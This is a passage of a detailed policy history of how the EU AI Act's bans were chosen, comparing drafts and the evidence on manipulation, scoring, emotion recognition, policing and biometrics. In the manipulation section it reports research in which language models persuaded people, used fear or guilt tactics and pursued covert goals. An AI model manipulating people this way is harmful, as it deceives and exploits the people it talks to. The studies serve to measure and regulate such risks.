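By November 2020, Commission officials had settled on four prohibited practices and drafted an impact assessment. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the quality of such assessments, gives an opinion on the draft before the Commission can propose a major law. The Board discussed this draft on 16 December 2020 and rejected it.

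Most of the objections reproduced in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) were about costs, the link with other planned laws and the thin description of the options. But the Board also wanted "a firm justification on what basis it selects the four prohibited practices". It asked the officials to consider alternatives to those four and present the options they had discarded. It added that policymakers needed to know about these choices before deciding.

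The officials had therefore chosen the bans before they had a justification that satisfied the Commission's own reviewers. They submitted a new version on 23 February 2021, and the Board's second opinion was positive. The Board praised the clearer content of the options and asked for further improvement only on the cost estimates. It did not comment on the reasons for the bans, so it is hard to tell whether it found them convincing or merely good enough.

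Meanwhile, on 12 January 2021, EDRi and more than 60 other campaigning organisations wrote to the Commission asking for red lines on uses including social scoring, predictive policing, AI that decides on welfare benefits, AI in border and migration control, and individual risk assessments in criminal law. On 29 March, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised members of Parliament stronger measures for applications that were incompatible with fundamental rights. On 1 April, 56 groups called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

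### The leaked draft of 2021

A draft of the law became public on 13 April 2021, eight days before the official proposal. In a letter to von der Leyen, EDRi (2021) dated the text to January. Causse (2021) published the full version in *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021*. The draft prohibited four practices: manipulation, exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, indiscriminate surveillance and general-purpose social scoring.

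The ban on surveillance was the most ambitious. It would have covered large-scale monitoring or tracking of people, online or in physical spaces, through their communications, location or other personal data. But it applied only to surveillance "in a generalised manner to all natural persons without differentiation". In a letter of 15 April, about 40 members of Parliament pointed out that no system could affect every person in the world, so the ban might never apply. They asked the Commission to cover all untargeted surveillance, however many people it affected.

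The draft also exempted public authorities, and anyone acting on their behalf, from the bans on manipulation, exploitation and indiscriminate surveillance if a law authorised the practice, its purpose was public security and there were appropriate safeguards. Science|Business reported at the time that the exemption extended to social scoring, but the draft's article lists only those three practices.

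EDRi and 14 other organisations argued that an exception for a goal as broad as public security would legitimise or even encourage the practices the article was supposed to forbid. The members of Parliament thought it would defeat the purpose of the ban because governments usually cite public security to justify mass surveillance. They pointed out that the courts had repeatedly struck down laws on the blanket collection of personal data, including the EU's own Data Retention Directive.

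The draft classed remote biometric identification in public places, including live facial recognition, as high-risk rather than banning it, and required users to obtain authorisation from a data protection authority. Both letters warned that these provisions could be read as a legal basis for surveillance that data protection law already prohibited. EDRi also noted that the bans omitted predictive policing, risk assessment in criminal justice, AI at borders, and the recognition of sensitive characteristics such as sexuality or ethnicity.

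### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission's official proposal also contained four bans, but not the same four. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes three as total and the fourth, on biometric identification, as partial.

| Practice | Leaked draft | Official proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban if an interface or the way it presents choices leads people to act, decide or form an opinion to their detriment | Ban only for subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm |
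| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Ban if a system targets the vulnerabilities or special circumstances of any person or group to their detriment | Ban only for specific vulnerable groups, such as children, and only for the same kinds of harm |
| Indiscriminate surveillance | Ban | No ban |
| General-purpose social scoring | Ban for companies and public authorities | Ban for public authorities only |
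| Live facial recognition in public | High-risk, with authorisation | Ban for police, except for listed purposes |
| Public-security exemption | Covers the first three practices | None for manipulation, exploitation or scoring |

The Commission had removed the general exemption and narrowed the bans. The leaked draft would have banned a website from using AI to arrange its pages so that customers buy insurance they don't need, because the customers decide to their own detriment. The official proposal would not have banned this, because the loss is financial and the technique is not subliminal. Its ban on scoring also would not have covered a company that rated people's trustworthiness across different parts of their lives.

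The proposal was in some ways stricter on public authorities than the leaked draft. The draft would have allowed a police force with legal authorisation to use AI to manipulate people for the sake of public security. The proposal banned this where the technique and the harm met its narrower definition. It also banned police from using live facial recognition, which the draft had only regulated, except for the listed purposes.

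The letters of April 2021 may not have caused these changes, even though the exemption they attacked was gone within days. The leaked text was about three months old by then, and the Commission could have rewritten it at any point since January. Von der Leyen's promise of 29 March suggests that the Commission was already considering stricter rules before the leak. There is clearer evidence that officials considered the campaigners' earlier letter, of 12 January, because they cited it in the impact assessment.

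The proposal treated the expert group's four candidates differently. It banned citizen scoring by public authorities and partially banned facial recognition. For covert AI, it set a transparency duty, which would require chatbot providers to let people know that they were talking to a machine. It did not cover autonomous weapons, because the Commission left purely military AI outside the law, citing the separate treaty rules for foreign and security policy. It also had no ban on self-improving AI or any of the other long-term risks that the group had moved to a footnote.

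### Why the Commission chose these bans

The final version of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) gives the reasons the Board had asked for. It states that the general purpose of the bans was to increase legal certainty and to set "clear red lines when AI cannot be used". This put the phrase "red lines", which the expert group had deleted two years earlier, back in an official document.

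Officials applied two tests, though they did not present them as such. The practice had to go against EU values and fundamental rights, and existing law had to provide too little protection against it. The Commission set out two similar conditions in its 2026 review.

For manipulation, the officials argued that algorithms were increasingly able to influence people's choices without their awareness, which interferes with personal autonomy. They pointed to similar recommendations from UNICEF and from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. For social scoring, they argued that rating citizens on a mass scale would unduly restrict their rights and conflict with democracy, freedom and the principle that the law should treat everyone equally and with dignity. They could cite the NGOs' letter of January 2021, the expert group's recommendation of June 2019 and a report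 by the European Parliament in support.

Neither explanation includes an estimate of how often the practice occurs or what benefits would be lost by banning it. The officials conceded in the same document that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. To compensate for this when drawing up the high-risk list, they took 132 uses of AI from a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, added others from the public consultation and from Parliament, and screened them all against ten criteria. They describe no comparable screening for the bans.

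The Board had also asked for alternatives. The impact assessment compares several designs for the whole law, including separate laws for each sector and a single law for all AI. But both designs contain the same bans, so comparing them could not show whether the list was right. The officials did mention that the EU could add the bans to existing laws. The ban on manipulation might go into the directive on unfair commercial practices, and the ban on scoring into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

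The officials discussed real alternatives only for biometric identification. Some civil society organisations wanted a complete ban in public spaces, which the officials rejected because it would rule out justified uses, for example when a terrorist attack was imminent. They also rejected applying only the ordinary high-risk requirements, since these would not prevent arbitrary abuse. They chose to prohibit some uses and attach extra conditions to the rest, such as limits on who could be on a watchlist and on where and for how long the system could run. In October 2020, Parliament had instead wanted to keep private companies from identifying people in public areas and to let public authorities do so under strict conditions.

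### The rejected candidates

The officials discarded two groups of candidates. The first was exploitative profiling and the micro-targeting of voters and consumers, which means using personal data to aim messages at the people most likely to respond. The officials accepted that many people considered these practices harmful, but the Commission had just proposed the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that dealt with them specifically. Data protection and consumer law also required transparency and either consent or a chance to opt out, which the officials thought guaranteed people's "free will and choice".

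The officials' point about overlap was reasonable, but they put too much confidence in consent. The Commission's own expert group had observed in its December 2018 draft that people online "give consent without consideration", and had called for entirely new ways of obtaining consent. Consumer law also covered some manipulation by hidden techniques, yet in that case the officials considered existing law too weak and proposed a ban. The impact assessment does not explain why the same law was enough for one practice and not for the other.

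The second group came from the NGOs' letter: predictive policing, AI for allocating social security benefits, AI in border and migration control, and individual risk assessments in criminal law. The officials described these contexts as sensitive but argued that the new requirements would make the systems sufficiently transparent, accurate and non-discriminatory, with meaningful human oversight. They therefore considered an outright ban unnecessary, and said it would give up benefits. Public authorities could use the systems to distribute scarce resources more effectively, and the systems might reduce discrimination, because human officials can be biased too.

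This is cost-benefit reasoning, whereas the case for banning social scoring rested on values. The officials did not ask whether a transparent and accurate scoring system under human oversight might also bring benefits, or whether predicting that a particular person will commit a crime might violate that person's dignity however good the safeguards were. The type of reasoning largely determined the answer in each case. The argument against banning the rejected candidates also depended on requirements that did not exist yet, so nobody could know whether they would work in a police station or an asylum office.

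One of the officials' own examples shows how little separated banned practices from permitted ones. In a footnote to the ban on social scoring, they mention two European systems that had scored people with discriminatory or disproportionate results: one in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, and SyRI in the Netherlands, which combined government databases to find people who might be committing benefit fraud. The officials could have explained that the ban covered general ratings of a person's trustworthiness, not decisions about a particular benefit. But they did not say whether a system like SyRI would be banned, even though they had used it to illustrate the practice they wanted to prohibit.

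## The evidence behind each ban

Strength of evidence does not explain the list of bans very well. The European Commission used invented examples to support its proposed ban on manipulation. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, one of the worst documented harms involving an algorithm in the EU, came from a kind of system that the Act mostly permits. In its 2026 review, the Commission wrote that "substantial evidence" of a gap might justify revising the bans. It would have been hard to justify several of the original eight bans by that standard.

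The case against some of the banned practices rests on evidence that they harm people, and the case against others rests on evidence that they do not work. For a few, there was little evidence of either. A tool's accuracy does not determine how much harm it does, since a useless tool may hurt hardly anyone and a very accurate one can do great damage.

### Manipulation

Commission officials illustrated the two bans on manipulation with hypothetical products. One played an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabs to push them to drive longer than was healthy and safe, and used AI to find the most effective frequency. The other was a talking doll that encouraged a child to take up increasingly dangerous challenges as if they were a game. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the examples "border on the fantastical".

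The sources in the impact assessment were not much stronger. The European Commission supported the claim that companies can design AI products to influence people subliminally by citing articles in *Wired* and *The Atlantic* about digital assistants, and responses to a White House request for information. For children, it cited an experiment in which children conformed to peer pressure from a group of robots while adults resisted it. This is evidence that machines can sway children, but not that anyone was selling a product that did so harmfully.

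Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since tested AI persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

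A second team (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points further. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

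The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Supplying many arguments quickly is not a hidden technique, so if the arguments are true, Article 5 does not forbid it, however persuasive it is.

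In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied something closer to the banned practice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, without telling most of them that a fifth of the titles were "sponsored".

| How participants chose | Share who chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
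|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The difference between the labelled and unlabelled chatbots was not statistically significant. This raises doubts about the Act's lighter rules, which rely heavily on disclosure. The ban on manipulation would not cover this case either, because choosing an e-book one later regrets is not significant harm. Most participants did not regret their choice. Once they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who preferred their book to a one-dollar bonus fell by only about five percentage points.

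Evidence on behaviour outside shopping is mixed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people do as well as on what they think. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, most of whom decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change how much they gave. This may differ from the Save the Children result because this chatbot gave advice, whereas the other was trying to win donations.

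None of these studies measured serious harm, and for ethical reasons they could not. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that researchers may not injure participants to see whether a model can cause the "significant harm" described in Article 5. The Google DeepMind team instead measured changes in belief and small commitments of money among 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's own Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, others talked to a model given only a covert goal, and the rest read information cards that also favoured one side.

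In the conversations about public policy, the first model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed opinions more than the cards did, but the first was not significantly more effective than the second. In the health experiments, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries. A regulator therefore cannot infer how much influence a model has from the number of manipulative phrases it uses, let alone how much harm it does.

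The research gives legislators a far better reason to worry about AI persuasion than the truck driver example did. It supports that worry better than it supports the ban they wrote, because the most effective technique found so far is legal and the measured harms are small.

### Social scoring

In June 2014, China's State Council published the plan behind the debate, an outline for building a "social credit system" by 2020 that was meant to make officials, companies, courts and citizens more trustworthy. Researchers who studied how the system operated found a mix of court and agency blacklists, points schemes in some cities, and voluntary commercial programmes. No national score for individuals existed, although foreign newspapers often described the system as a single score for every citizen.

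The patchwork could still hurt people. Someone who ignored a court judgment could be blacklisted from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Yet when the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users in 2018, around 80% approved of social credit systems. Their approval is hard to interpret because criticising the government is risky in China, and a practice can violate rights even if most people like it. But European legislators partly misunderstood the system they most wanted to keep out.

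The better evidence came from Europe, where the Dutch authorities used SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, in poorer neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court could not check how the system worked, and the people it assessed had no way of knowing. But the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. A government could read the ruling as a reason to ban such systems, but it could at least as easily read it as a reason to add safeguards, which is what the high-risk tier does.

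The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to identify vulnerable children early by giving families points for risk factors, including missed medical appointments and a parent's unemployment or mental illness. After heavy criticism, Denmark did not extend the model nationally. The Commission's 2021 proposal seems to echo this case. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the Commission expected the ban to cover a system that identified children at risk from trivial parental "misbehaviour", such as missing a doctor's appointment or getting divorced. The evidence therefore showed a bad plan more than harm done to families.

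Later cases have strengthened the argument. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a fraud list that the Dutch tax administration kept, using data from its own systems, other public authorities and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found that the list had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. But that finding rested on privacy law, and when the Forum wrote its analysis, no authority had announced any action under the scoring ban.

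### Emotion recognition

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition, although scientists had already published strong evidence against it. The main source is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. It examined the common belief that a scowl means anger, a smile means happiness, and so on for six emotions.

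The review sets three requirements for inferring emotions from faces. People who feel an emotion must usually make the matching face (reliability), they must seldom make it when they feel something else (specificity), and both must hold across situations and cultures (generalisability). The review cites an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, which found that people made the expected face in only about 19% of emotional episodes on average. That is better than chance, but software that looks for scowls would miss most angry people.

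Specificity is the larger gap, because most studies do not report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a camera checks workers 1,000 times and they are angry on 50 of those occasions. They scowl 19% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. The camera then records:

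- 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 scowls from anger
- 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 scowls from something else

Only one scowl in six would indicate anger, and this assumes that the software detects every scowl perfectly. Better cameras would not help.

Field studies of judo fighters support this. In one, only eight of 55 winners gave the kind of smile psychologists associate with genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time. In another, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. The smile depended more on having an audience than on how happy the winners said they were.

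Later research has not fully settled the matter. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces therefore carry some information about feelings, but a pattern across thousands of videos may be of little use to a manager who wants to know what one employee felt at a particular moment.

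The European Commission wrote in its impact assessment that there were "serious doubts as to the scientific nature and reliability" of systems that read emotions and other characteristics. Its source for this was an article in the technology news site *The Verge* about emotion recognition. The Commission also mentioned iBorderCtrl, a project that tested lie detection at the borders of Greece, Hungary and Latvia.

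Legislators had taken the science more seriously by the time they adopted the ban. Recital 44 of the Act cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, in almost the same words as Barrett and colleagues' three requirements. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the recital treats emotion recognition as an accuracy problem, which better technology might solve. It argues that the mistake is to assume that outward signs correspond to inner states at all.

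The ban on emotion recognition protects employees but not customers mainly because of the imbalance of power at work and in education, which Recital 44 cites. Scientific doubts about the technology cannot explain the difference, because customers' faces are no easier to read. The same reason would apply to asylum seekers at a border, where the Commission asked for more evidence before considering a wider ban.

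### Predictive policing

Most field evaluations test software that predicts where crime will happen, which the Act does not ban. George Mohler and colleagues published the most favourable one in 2015. In randomised trials in Los Angeles, their algorithm predicted up to about twice as much crime as police analysts did, and patrols that followed its predictions were associated with a fall in crime of about 7%. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, which sold the software. An independent trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which the RAND Corporation evaluated in 2014, found no significant effect on property crime.

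A later audit was worse for PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica. In 2023, the news organisation *The Markup* checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below 0.5%. The test was strict, since the type, place and period of the crime all had to match, and police patrols might have deterred some crimes. Even so, the predictions were probably of little use to officers.

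The best-known evaluation of predictions about people concerns Chicago's list of residents most at risk of involvement in gun violence. RAND researchers followed the 426 people on the 2013 version. Being on the list did not make them less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police appear to have used the list to find suspects rather than to protect the people on it.

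Researchers have also examined COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants in Florida who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white ones. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true when the groups have different rates of rearrest. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, no better than untrained people recruited online.

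The European evidence was thinner. In the impact assessment, officials listed systems in Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands without reporting whether any reduced crime. They did report that ProKid, a discontinued Amsterdam tool that assessed children's risk of future offending, used postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

This evidence does not match the line the Act draws between banned and high-risk tools. COMPAS scores people whom the police have already arrested, so a similar tool in Europe would be high-risk. The place-based software with a success rate below 0.5% would usually be neither banned nor high-risk. The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality, and none of these studies tested such a tool on its own. The argument for that ban rests mainly on the principle that the state should judge people on what they have done.

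### Face scraping

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media and let police forces search them. It became widely known in January 2020. In February 2021, Canada's privacy commissioners concluded that it had carried out mass surveillance, and Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using it unlawfully. The European Commission did not propose a ban on scraping, and its impact assessment cited a news article about the "Clearview AI scandal" only for information about facial recognition in Germany and France.

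European regulators then reached much the same conclusion. In 2022, the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview 20 million euros for collecting biometric data without a legal basis, and in 2024 the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no business in Europe.

These findings are unusually clear evidence that a company had violated people's rights on a huge scale. They did not depend on the software making mistakes, and it was very accurate in US government tests. They also show that scraping faces in this way was already illegal under the GDPR. The Commission's test for a new ban is whether other EU laws leave a gap, and by that test the case for a ban was weaker than the case against the practice. Europe already had a law against it but lacked a way to make an American company obey.

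### Live facial recognition

Early criticism of facial recognition was largely about errors. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The impact assessment cites the study as an example of how AI can discriminate, although classifying faces by sex is a different task from recognising a particular person.

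The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms in 2019. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. Many algorithms had the highest false match rates for people of African and East Asian descent, and the lowest for people of Eastern European descent. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences.

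Early police trials went badly too. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six deployments of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. They could verify only eight of the system's 42 matches as correct. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal in London held that the South Wales force had used the technology unlawfully. The judges' main objection, which the Commission quoted in the impact assessment, was that it was unclear who could be on a watchlist and where the police could use the cameras. They also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias.

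The technology has improved a lot. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software the two forces were using by then. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it recognised 89% of those on the list and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. At stricter settings, the differences between ethnic groups were no longer statistically significant. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts. Eight of the ten were for Black people, which is worrying, but there were too few alerts to infer much about the cause.

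Searches of stored images may now be a bigger problem than live searches, though the Act treats them more leniently. In December 2025, the Home Office published tests of the software that British police use to compare a suspect's picture with their database. At one setting, searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects.

If the ban were based only on error rates, the line would therefore fall elsewhere and would move whenever the software improved. Legislators relied on an objection that holds even when the software makes no errors, because a camera that recognises everybody correctly is better at tracking people on their way to a protest or a clinic than one that makes mistakes.

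### Welfare fraud and hiring

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and told them to repay the money, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. From 2013, the administration used a self-learning model to choose which claims officials should check. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used nationality as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

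The algorithm was only one cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch law at the time made parents repay their entire benefit for small mistakes, and Dutch officials ignored complaints for years. But none of the Act's bans had comparable evidence of harm to so many identifiable people in Europe. EU officials had nevertheless rejected a ban on AI that allocates benefits, and the Act classes such systems as high-risk.

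The Commission has since taken two positions on fraud detection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a scheme much like the Dutch one as prohibited social scoring: a tax authority rates child benefit recipients' fraud risk by criteria such as low income or nationality, which could lead to unjust treatment and severe financial hardship. In its 2026 review, the Commission discussed incidents in which an algorithm had flagged housing benefit recipients, causing unnecessary investigations and violations of their rights. It listed these among the incidents that the high-risk rules probably already covered.

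The positions are compatible if the ban applies only where the criteria or the consequences are disproportionate. On that reading, a fraud detection system that uses relevant data and treats people fairly is high-risk, but it would be illegal if it used worse data. An authority might not learn whether its system is legal until after it has sent the letters.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that careful design does not always solve this. The city built a model to pick out welfare applications for closer checks, and its developers tested it for bias and consulted outside experts. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that an early version wrongly flagged too many migrants. After the developers corrected this, the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women in a live pilot in 2023, and the city abandoned it. The safeguards arguably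 worked, because they exposed the problem before the model did much damage, but they did not produce a fair model.

Hiring tools have a similar record, with fewer identified victims. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment system because it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". The system had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, of the University of Washington, gave three language models more than 550 real CVs under different names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%.

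The impact assessment warned that hiring tools could discriminate when filtering candidates, and cited a finding that advertising algorithms showed highly paid jobs more often to men. The Commission's 2026 review also found incidents involving CV-scanning software and concluded that Annex III already covered them. Employers defend the tools mainly by arguing that human recruiters are biased too, which is true and makes it harder to compare the tools with a ban. Rejected candidates would not be considered more fairly under a ban if the recruiter who replaced the software had the same prejudices and left no record of them.

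### How the cases compare

| Practice | Evidence of harm | Evidence that the tool fails | Claimed benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Hypothetical in 2021; later experiments show influence but not serious harm | Little; AI persuades well | Few defend hidden techniques | Ban if significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring | Chinese blacklists; Dutch privacy violations; a Danish plan | Little testing | Few defend general scores of trustworthiness | Ban on disproportionate or unrelated treatment |
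| Emotion recognition | Little direct evidence | Strong for faces | Safety, health, customer service | Ban at work and in education; otherwise high-risk |
| Predicting crime by individuals | More arrests in Chicago; unequal errors in Florida | Considerable, mostly for tools outside the ban | Preventing crime | Ban if based solely on profiling; otherwise mostly high-risk |
| Face scraping | Strong: regulators found mass privacy violations | Hardly any; the software is accurate | Identifying suspects and victims | Ban if untargeted |
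| Live facial recognition | An unlawful British deployment; false alerts | Strong at first, much weaker now | Finding suspects and missing people | Ban for police, with exceptions |
| Welfare-fraud detection | Very strong: the Dutch scandal | Considerable | Saving public money | Mostly high-risk |
| Hiring tools | Moderate: biased rankings | Moderate | Faster and possibly fairer selection | High-risk |

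Neither evidence column predicts which practices are banned. Welfare-fraud detection has the worst record of harm but is mostly permitted, while face scraping is banned even though the software works. The column on benefits fits the bans better. Governments and employers have to check welfare claims and choose between applicants anyway, so they can present AI as a better way to do a legitimate job. Hardly anyone argues openly for banned practices such as secretly manipulating people or rating citizens' general trustworthiness.

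That fit is partly due to how the bans were worded. Legislators exempted many useful applications, such as medical and safety uses of emotion recognition, so the practices that remained banned were bound to look less beneficial. Eight cases are also too few to separate the influence of the benefits from the influence of the organisations that claim them. A tax authority can explain to a minister why it needs an algorithm, while the parents it wrongly accuses usually organise only later.

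RAND published its Chicago study of crime prediction in 2016, the main review of emotion recognition appeared in 2019, and Clearview became notorious for scraping photos of faces in 2020. The Commission left all three practices off its list of proposed bans in 2021, but the final Act banned versions of all three. Regulators fined Clearview between the proposal and the final Act, but the scientific case against reading emotions and predicting crimes hardly changed in that time.

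## How Parliament and governments changed the list, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained four bans, and the final Act contained eight. All four additions came from Parliament: emotion recognition at work and in education, crime prediction based solely on profiling, untargeted scraping of face images, and biometric categorisation (inferring traits such as religion from biometric data). The national governments accepted all four in the final negotiation, but only after offering much weaker versions of some, and they wrote much of the final wording.

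### Who asked for more bans

Data protection authorities were among the first to criticise the Commission's short list. On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. They called for a ban on inferring people's emotions, except for a few purposes such as health and research, and a ban on using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. According to García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, also suggested further bans, though none of these bodies votes on EU laws.

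Campaigners made similar demands. In November 2021, 123 organisations signed a joint statement on the Act. Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, was one of the most active on policing. It first called for a ban on crime prediction in 2021 and then campaigned for it with EDRi and more than 50 other organisations, according to its *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems*.

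Many members of Parliament were easy to persuade. In a non-binding resolution of 6 October 2021, Parliament had already opposed police use of AI to predict who is likely to commit a crime, and called for a ban on their use of private facial recognition databases such as Clearview AI's.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the Act. Their draft of April 2022 added a ban on predicting crimes by individuals. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, welcomed this in *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act* but criticised the draft for leaving out bans on emotion recognition and on crime predictions about places and groups. In June 2023, Parliament voted to ban all of these.

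That sequence suggests that the campaigners had some influence. *Substantial Changes Proposed to EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, links Parliament's biometric bans to intense lobbying by civil society and EU bodies. But the campaigners' influence is hard to separate from that of the data protection authorities, who had asked for some of the same bans, or from what members already believed in 2021.

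### The governments' position of December 2022

The governments widened two of the Commission's four bans in their negotiating position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). They extended the ban on social scoring to cover private companies, and they extended the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to protect people made vulnerable by their social or economic situation. They also proposed letting police use live facial recognition for a wider range of purposes.

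The governments proposed lighter rules for most of the practices that Parliament later voted to ban. Anyone using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation would generally have to inform the people exposed to it. Emotion recognition by police or border authorities would be high-risk, and so would software that predicts whether a particular person will offend. The governments proposed no specific rule for face scraping. They also removed "crime analytics" (software that searches large sets of data about people for hidden patterns) from the high-risk list.

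The Council put much of its effort into limiting the Act's effect on the police. The governments added an explicit exemption for national security and relaxed several duties on police forces that use high-risk systems. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* reports that police were uneasy about a single law for all uses of AI, and that some member states wanted a separate one for law enforcement.

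### Parliament's position of June 2023

In May 2023, Parliament's committees approved a much longer list of bans, set out in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted the list on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the procedure, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This large majority gave Parliament's negotiators a strong mandate.

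Parliament also rewrote the Commission's original bans. It extended the ban on manipulation, which had covered only subliminal techniques, to include deceptive techniques that people can perceive. It also replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", which can include financial loss, and deleted every exception to the ban on live facial recognition.

The table compares the Council's position, the amendments the European Parliament adopted, and the final text, which Parliament approved in March 2024 (European Parliament, 2024).

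| Practice | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Words that narrowed the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border authorities | Ban in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | "workplace and education institutions"; "medical or safety reasons" |
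| Crime prediction | High-risk | Ban on predicting criminal or administrative offences by individuals or groups from profiling, personality, location or past crimes | Ban on predicting that an individual will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality | "solely" |
| Face scraping | No specific rule | Ban on building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Almost the same | "untargeted", already in Parliament's text |
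| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | Ban on sorting people by any sensitive or protected trait, except for approved therapy with consent | Ban on inferring any of six listed traits about individuals, with exceptions for labelling datasets and for some police work | "individually"; the closed list of traits; "in the area of law enforcement" |

### How the wording narrowed

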